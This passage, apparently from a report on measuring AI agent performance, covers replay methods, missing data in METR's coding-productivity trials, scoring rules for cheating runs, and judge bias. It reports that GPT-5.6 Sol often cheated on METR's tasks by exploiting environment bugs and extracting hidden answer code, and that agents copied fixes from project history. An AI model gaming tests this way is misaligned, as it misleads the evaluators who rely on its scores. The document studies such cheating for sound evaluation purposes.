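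Exact replay may be impossible when an outside company runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared the responses to four pairs of identical requests, sent to one hosted model with the same seed, and no pair matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs is a very small sample, but evaluators who use hosted models should plan to compare success rates over many continuations.

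### When replay is impractical or too narrow

Outside services can change between the original run and the replay. In one SymTrace replay, Wikipedia rejected a data request it had answered in the original run. Even when SymTrace had reproduced everything before the chosen step, the same failure recurred in only 80.78% of replays, compared with 67.97% of complete reruns. Most replays reused only two or three recorded steps, so much of the run could still differ.

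Recording the services' responses only partly solves this problem. The recording contains responses only to the original agent's requests, but an intervention may lead the agent to make new requests. The evaluator then needs a live service or a simulation, and if a simulation is used, the result depends on how realistic it is.

Some actions can't be undone before a replay. An evaluator can restore an agent's files but can't unsend an email to a customer or reverse all its effects. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem by using a simulated shop. In live systems, random withholding may be easier because the evaluator doesn't have to restore an earlier state.

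Replay can also take a lot of computing time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, used replay to train coding agents by comparing the agent's actions with alternatives from the same point. Training took 321 hours of H100 chip time, compared with 188 hours for a standard method that used the same number of ordinary runs. They also trained only on tasks that gave consistent results over three reruns. An evaluation with the same filter would leave out failures caused by unreliable tools.

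The estimated effect applies only to the points that the evaluator replays. Xiao and colleagues corrupted observations about a quarter of the way through each run, and the effect of a refresh may differ near the end. To estimate the effect on triggered runs, an evaluator should sample from every time the trigger fired, including in runs that later succeeded.

The sample also needs the same mix of easy and hard tasks as the runs in which the warning fired, or its results need to be weighted to match that mix. In the earlier 1,000-run example, an evaluator who replayed equal numbers of easy and hard runs without weighting the results would find an average effect of 7.5 points instead of the correct 9.

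## Runs, tasks and people missing from the data

A controlled trial or a replay gives a fair comparison only for the cases it includes, so the result can mislead if the people, tasks or runs that respond most to an intervention drop out. Two randomised trials of AI coding tools, run less than a year apart, show how quickly this can become a problem.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the earlier trial in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI tools on it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%, as Davison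 reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?*

The second trial began in August 2025 and had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the following changes in the time a task took when developers could use AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
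| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI probably helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but calls the new data very weak evidence of how much more. Both of the later intervals include zero change. The shift from +19% to −18% also doesn't compare like with like, because only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and the keenest users of AI may not have taken part.

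Developers increasingly told METR that they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part because of this. If the people who expect the most from AI also gain the most, their absence makes the average benefit look too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction. The lower pay may also have deterred some people for reasons unrelated to AI, and the direction of that bias is unknown.

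Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Withholding these tasks also makes the benefit of AI look too small.

Refusals and withheld tasks came before the random draw, so the comparison remains fair for the developers and tasks in the trial. Unfinished tasks arise after the draw, so they can bias the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

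Suppose developers have 100 tasks, half short and half long. Short tasks take 2 hours with or without AI. Long tasks take 10 hours without AI and 5 with it. The developers are allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen half of the short tasks and a randomly chosen half of the long ones.

| What developers do | Average without AI | Average with AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit and finish every task | 6.0 hours | 3.5 hours | 42% less time |
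| Hold back all the long tasks | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours | None |
| Abandon 20 of the 25 long tasks without AI | 3.3 hours | 3.5 hours | 5% more time |

If developers leave long tasks out of the trial, it correctly finds no effect on short ones. If they abandon long tasks after random assignment, AI appears to slow them down, although it didn't slow down any task. The bias would go the other way if developers abandoned short tasks because they weren't worth doing by hand. In METR's trial, developers probably abandoned the tasks that AI would have shortened most, which would again hide some of the benefit.

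TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated how much the missing cases could matter. The observed speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD assumed that half of the cases were missing and that these would have shown effects near the top of the observed range, which gave a speedup of about 20%. This is only a rough illustration. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no confidence intervals. The true effect on the missing tasks could also be larger than any effect in the data.

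### Trials, transcripts and surveys miss different cases

METR proposes shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept working without AI. It also suggests giving developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from holding any back. Another option is to have each developer use AI for all tasks or for none. This would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but it would put off more developers and make effects harder to detect. METR also plans to rely more on observational data, questionnaires and tests of agents working alone.

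Observational data can have the opposite bias. METR (2026) examined 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from seven of its staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff member spent. The staff completed these tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI. But the transcripts contain only tasks on which people chose to use AI, so METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit on the overall gain. For example, someone who works four times as fast with AI for four hours, then spends four hours in meetings, does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall gain of 2.5 times.

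AI also leads people to take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) therefore distinguishes three quantities: the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it, the time it saves on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. If people choose their tasks sensibly, the gain in value should lie between the two time savings. It should be at least as large as the saving on the old tasks, because a worker with AI could have kept doing those tasks faster. The saving on the new tasks overstates the gain, because without AI the worker would have chosen the old tasks over doing the new ones slowly.

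Even an estimate for old tasks can be too high if the time savings come from selected cases. METR (2026) describes a calculation that applies an 80% time saving from conversations with Claude to a standard list of occupational tasks, which gives a gain in output of about 17%. METR thinks this is probably too high, because the savings come from the requests people chose to make to Claude, which may not represent the broader tasks on the list.

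Survey results depend on who responds. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was asked. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial.

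Adding missing cases can also change an estimate of how fast AI is improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The documentation for one of Anthropic's models had put the figure at 1.7. METR says the difference arose because it included unreleased models, but its interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, contains both figures.

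### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators can also create gaps in the data by discarding runs. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a task takes a person when the model completes it half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that this is not how long a model can keep working. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

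Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
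|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

A simpler invented example shows where such differences come from. An agent makes 100 runs. It works honestly in 60 and succeeds in 45 of those. It cheats in 40 and passes in 36 of those. Its success rate is 45% if all cheating runs count as failures, 75% (45 out of 60) if the evaluator discards them, and 81% if the cheating runs that pass count as successes.

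The 45% correctly measures how often the agent passes by permitted means. But if cheating had been impossible, anywhere from none to all of the 40 cheating runs might have passed, so the pass rate could have been anywhere from 45% to 85%. The 75% is a correct estimate of that rate only if those runs would have passed as often as the honest ones.

That is unlikely if the agent cheats mainly on hard tasks. Suppose half of the 100 runs are on short tasks and half on long ones. The agent makes 45 honest runs on short tasks and succeeds in 42 (93%), but makes only 15 on long tasks and succeeds in 3 (20%). Discarding the runs with cheating leaves 60 runs, three-quarters of them on short tasks. Weighting short and long tasks equally would lower the estimate from 75% to 57%. Even 57% may be too high, since the agent may cheat on a long task only when it is stuck.

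In METR's test, discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. Reweighting can't replace the missing data, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

The choice of rule can also reverse the apparent effect of an intervention. Suppose the evaluator runs the agent another 100 times with a warning against cheating. The agent now cheats in 10 runs, passing 9 of them, and succeeds in 50 of the 90 honest runs.

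| Treatment of cheating runs | Without warning | With warning | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| Discard | 75% | 56% | −19 |
| Count as successes | 81% | 59% | −22 |

The warning raises the number of honest successes from 45 to 50. But it also adds 30 honest runs, most of which fail, so it looks harmful if the evaluator discards the cheating runs. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the warning affects which runs the evaluator discards.

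### Time-outs, crashes and unfinished runs

Dropping runs without a final answer can hide harm in the same way. In the trial of a critic that interrupted agents, MiniMax's success rate on HotPotQA fell by more than 25 points with the critic, and nearly half of its runs with the critic ended without an answer. If the researchers had dropped all runs without an answer, the success rate would have been about 66% without the critic and between 64% and 71% with it, so the loss would have largely disappeared.

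Evaluators should decide on exclusions before they see any results, and use only reasons that the intervention can't affect. For example, they could exclude a task with a missing file if the file is missing in both groups. Crashes are harder to classify because the intervention may cause some of them. A warning message can't cause a power cut, but if it tells an agent to run more tests, the agent may run out of memory. If evaluators rerun crashed attempts, they should apply the same rule to both groups and report how often each group crashed.

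They should also report how many runs they assigned to each group and how many succeeded, failed, timed out, crashed or went missing for another reason. The invented results below show why.

| Group | Successes | Failures | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| With the intervention | 52 | 30 | 18 |

If the evaluator drops runs without a result, the success rates are 52% and 63%, a gain of 11 points. If those runs count as failures, the gain is 2 points. The 2-point gain is the relevant figure if the runs timed out, since the user then got nothing from them.

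But if the agent finished and the evaluator lost the results, nobody knows how those runs ended, though the evaluator can calculate bounds on the effect. In the worst case for the intervention, all 18 missing runs with it failed and all 4 without it succeeded, so the effect is 52 − 54 = −2 points. In the best case, the reverse happened, and the effect is 70 − 50 = +20 points. These bounds don't include the uncertainty due to chance.

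*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) describes in detail the missing data in a study that used language models to judge 8,750 coding results. One judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding after 7,653 of them. Before reading any of the verdicts on these results, Li limited the main analysis to the other three judges and logged the change. Another judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, initially failed to respond to 15 requests. These involved only nine tasks, so the failures were probably not random. Li retried the requests, then repeated the analysis without those nine tasks for every agent, and the main patterns remained. Li kept the plan and the log in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet verify when each decision was made.

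### Faulty tasks and misleading passes

Removing faulty tasks can be justified, but it can also greatly change a score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. The faults included ambiguous instructions, database errors and expected answers that broke the airline's own policy. Across 13 models, the average chance of solving a task in all five attempts was 20.8% on the full 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without known faults. These averages imply a rate of only 1.6% on the removed tasks.

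These tasks were faulty before any run started, so removing them is easier to defend than discarding runs because the agent cheated. But Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially the more capable agents. They were therefore less likely to find faults that let an agent pass when it should have failed, so 40.0% may be somewhat too high.

Impossible tasks also lower the average gain from an intervention. Unlike faults that affect only some agents, they can't make a useless intervention look helpful, because every agent fails them with or without it.

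Kirgis and colleagues give many examples of what evaluators can miss if they look only at the final score. An agent may pass a coding task by copying the fix from the project's later history, or fail because it refused the task or lacked a necessary tool. Agents with similar scores can also pose different risks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on the airline tasks, but customers were roughly four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy. Evaluators can find these differences by reading the logs, but Kirgis and colleagues advise against drawing causal conclusions from them without an experiment or something close to one.

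### Judges that accept more failures from stronger agents

A judge can also put a run in the wrong category by calling a failure a success. Language models judged outcomes in several of the studies described earlier, including those behind Meta's 90% recovery rate and Bob's grades. If a judge makes the same mistakes with and without an intervention, real differences will look smaller. If the intervention changes how often the judge makes mistakes, the comparison can be wrong in either direction.

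Let p be the true success rate, a the share of successes that the judge accepts, and b the share of failures that it accepts. The success rate according to the judge is then

p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 40% of failures. The judged success rate is 65%. Now suppose the agent gets a message to tidy up its code. It still succeeds half the time, but its failures look more convincing, so the judge accepts 60% of them. The judged success rate rises to 75%, so the message appears to add 10 percentage points even though it had no effect on actual success.

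Li's results suggest that judges can be misled like this. Li compared three judges' verdicts with test results for 35 coding agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents used different models or settings with versions of the same scaffold. Each judge saw the problem description and the agent's code changes, but not the test results. For a typical agent, two judges each accepted about 66% of the changes that failed the tests, and the third accepted 40%.

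The judges accepted failures more often from stronger agents, even on the same tasks. Acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the more successful half of the agents than for the rest. Li found the same pattern among eight agents that used another scaffold, though on the same 250 tasks. These comparisons don't prove that greater ability makes failures more convincing, and Li didn't test an intervention like the message in the example.

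Some of the accepted failures may have been correct, since tests can reject valid solutions. Li had another model review a sample of them, and the model disagreed with the tests in 23.4% of cases. But it disagreed about equally often for strong and weak agents, so wrongly rejected solutions don't seem to explain the pattern.

Li also tested whether the agents' accounts of their work swayed the judges. Judges saw the code changes alone, with the agent's final message, or, as a placebo, with the same agent's message from a different task. Adding the agent's final message changed the rate at which judges accepted failures by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of these effects was clearly different from zero. The pattern therefore probably comes from the code itself, at least for these judges.

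The errors matter when an evaluator compares two similar agents. In one of Li's comparisons, a newer configuration of Claude Sonnet changed the success rate on the tests by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to +4.4), but two of the judges' scores showed improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Across 20 pairs of agents and three judges, the judges' scores showed a clear improvement in eight cases where the tests were inconclusive and missed three improvements that the tests had detected, for an overall disagreement rate of 18%. In simulations, judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent disagreed with the tests about a third of the time, so errors that do depend on the agent don't always lead to worse decisions.

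Judges don't always favour the stronger agent. On customer-service tasks in a shop, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, measured by the final state of the database, but GPT-6 Sol judged GPT-4o to be 17.8 points better. Unlike GPT-4o, Claude often used a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the shop's policy prohibited. The database score ignored this rule, but Sol applied a stricter standard and cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations.

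Correcting the judge with labelled runs from before the intervention can make the error worse. In the example of the tidier code, an evaluator might learn from earlier runs that the judge accepts 90% of successes and 40% of failures. Solving the formula for p gives a corrected success rate of

(75% − 40%) / (90% − 40%) = 70%

with the message. The true rate is still 50%, so the apparent gain has doubled from 10 points to 20. When Li corrected the verdicts on newer agents with error rates from older ones, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

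A safer approach is to pick a random sample of tasks and check their runs, both with and without the intervention, using a more reliable method such as running tests or asking experts. In Li's simulations with 80 tasks, these checks alone gave a 95% interval about 14.9 points wide, and combining them with the judge's verdicts on all the tasks narrowed it to 14.2 points. Either way, an evaluator with a sample of that size usually couldn't distinguish a 5-point improvement from no effect.
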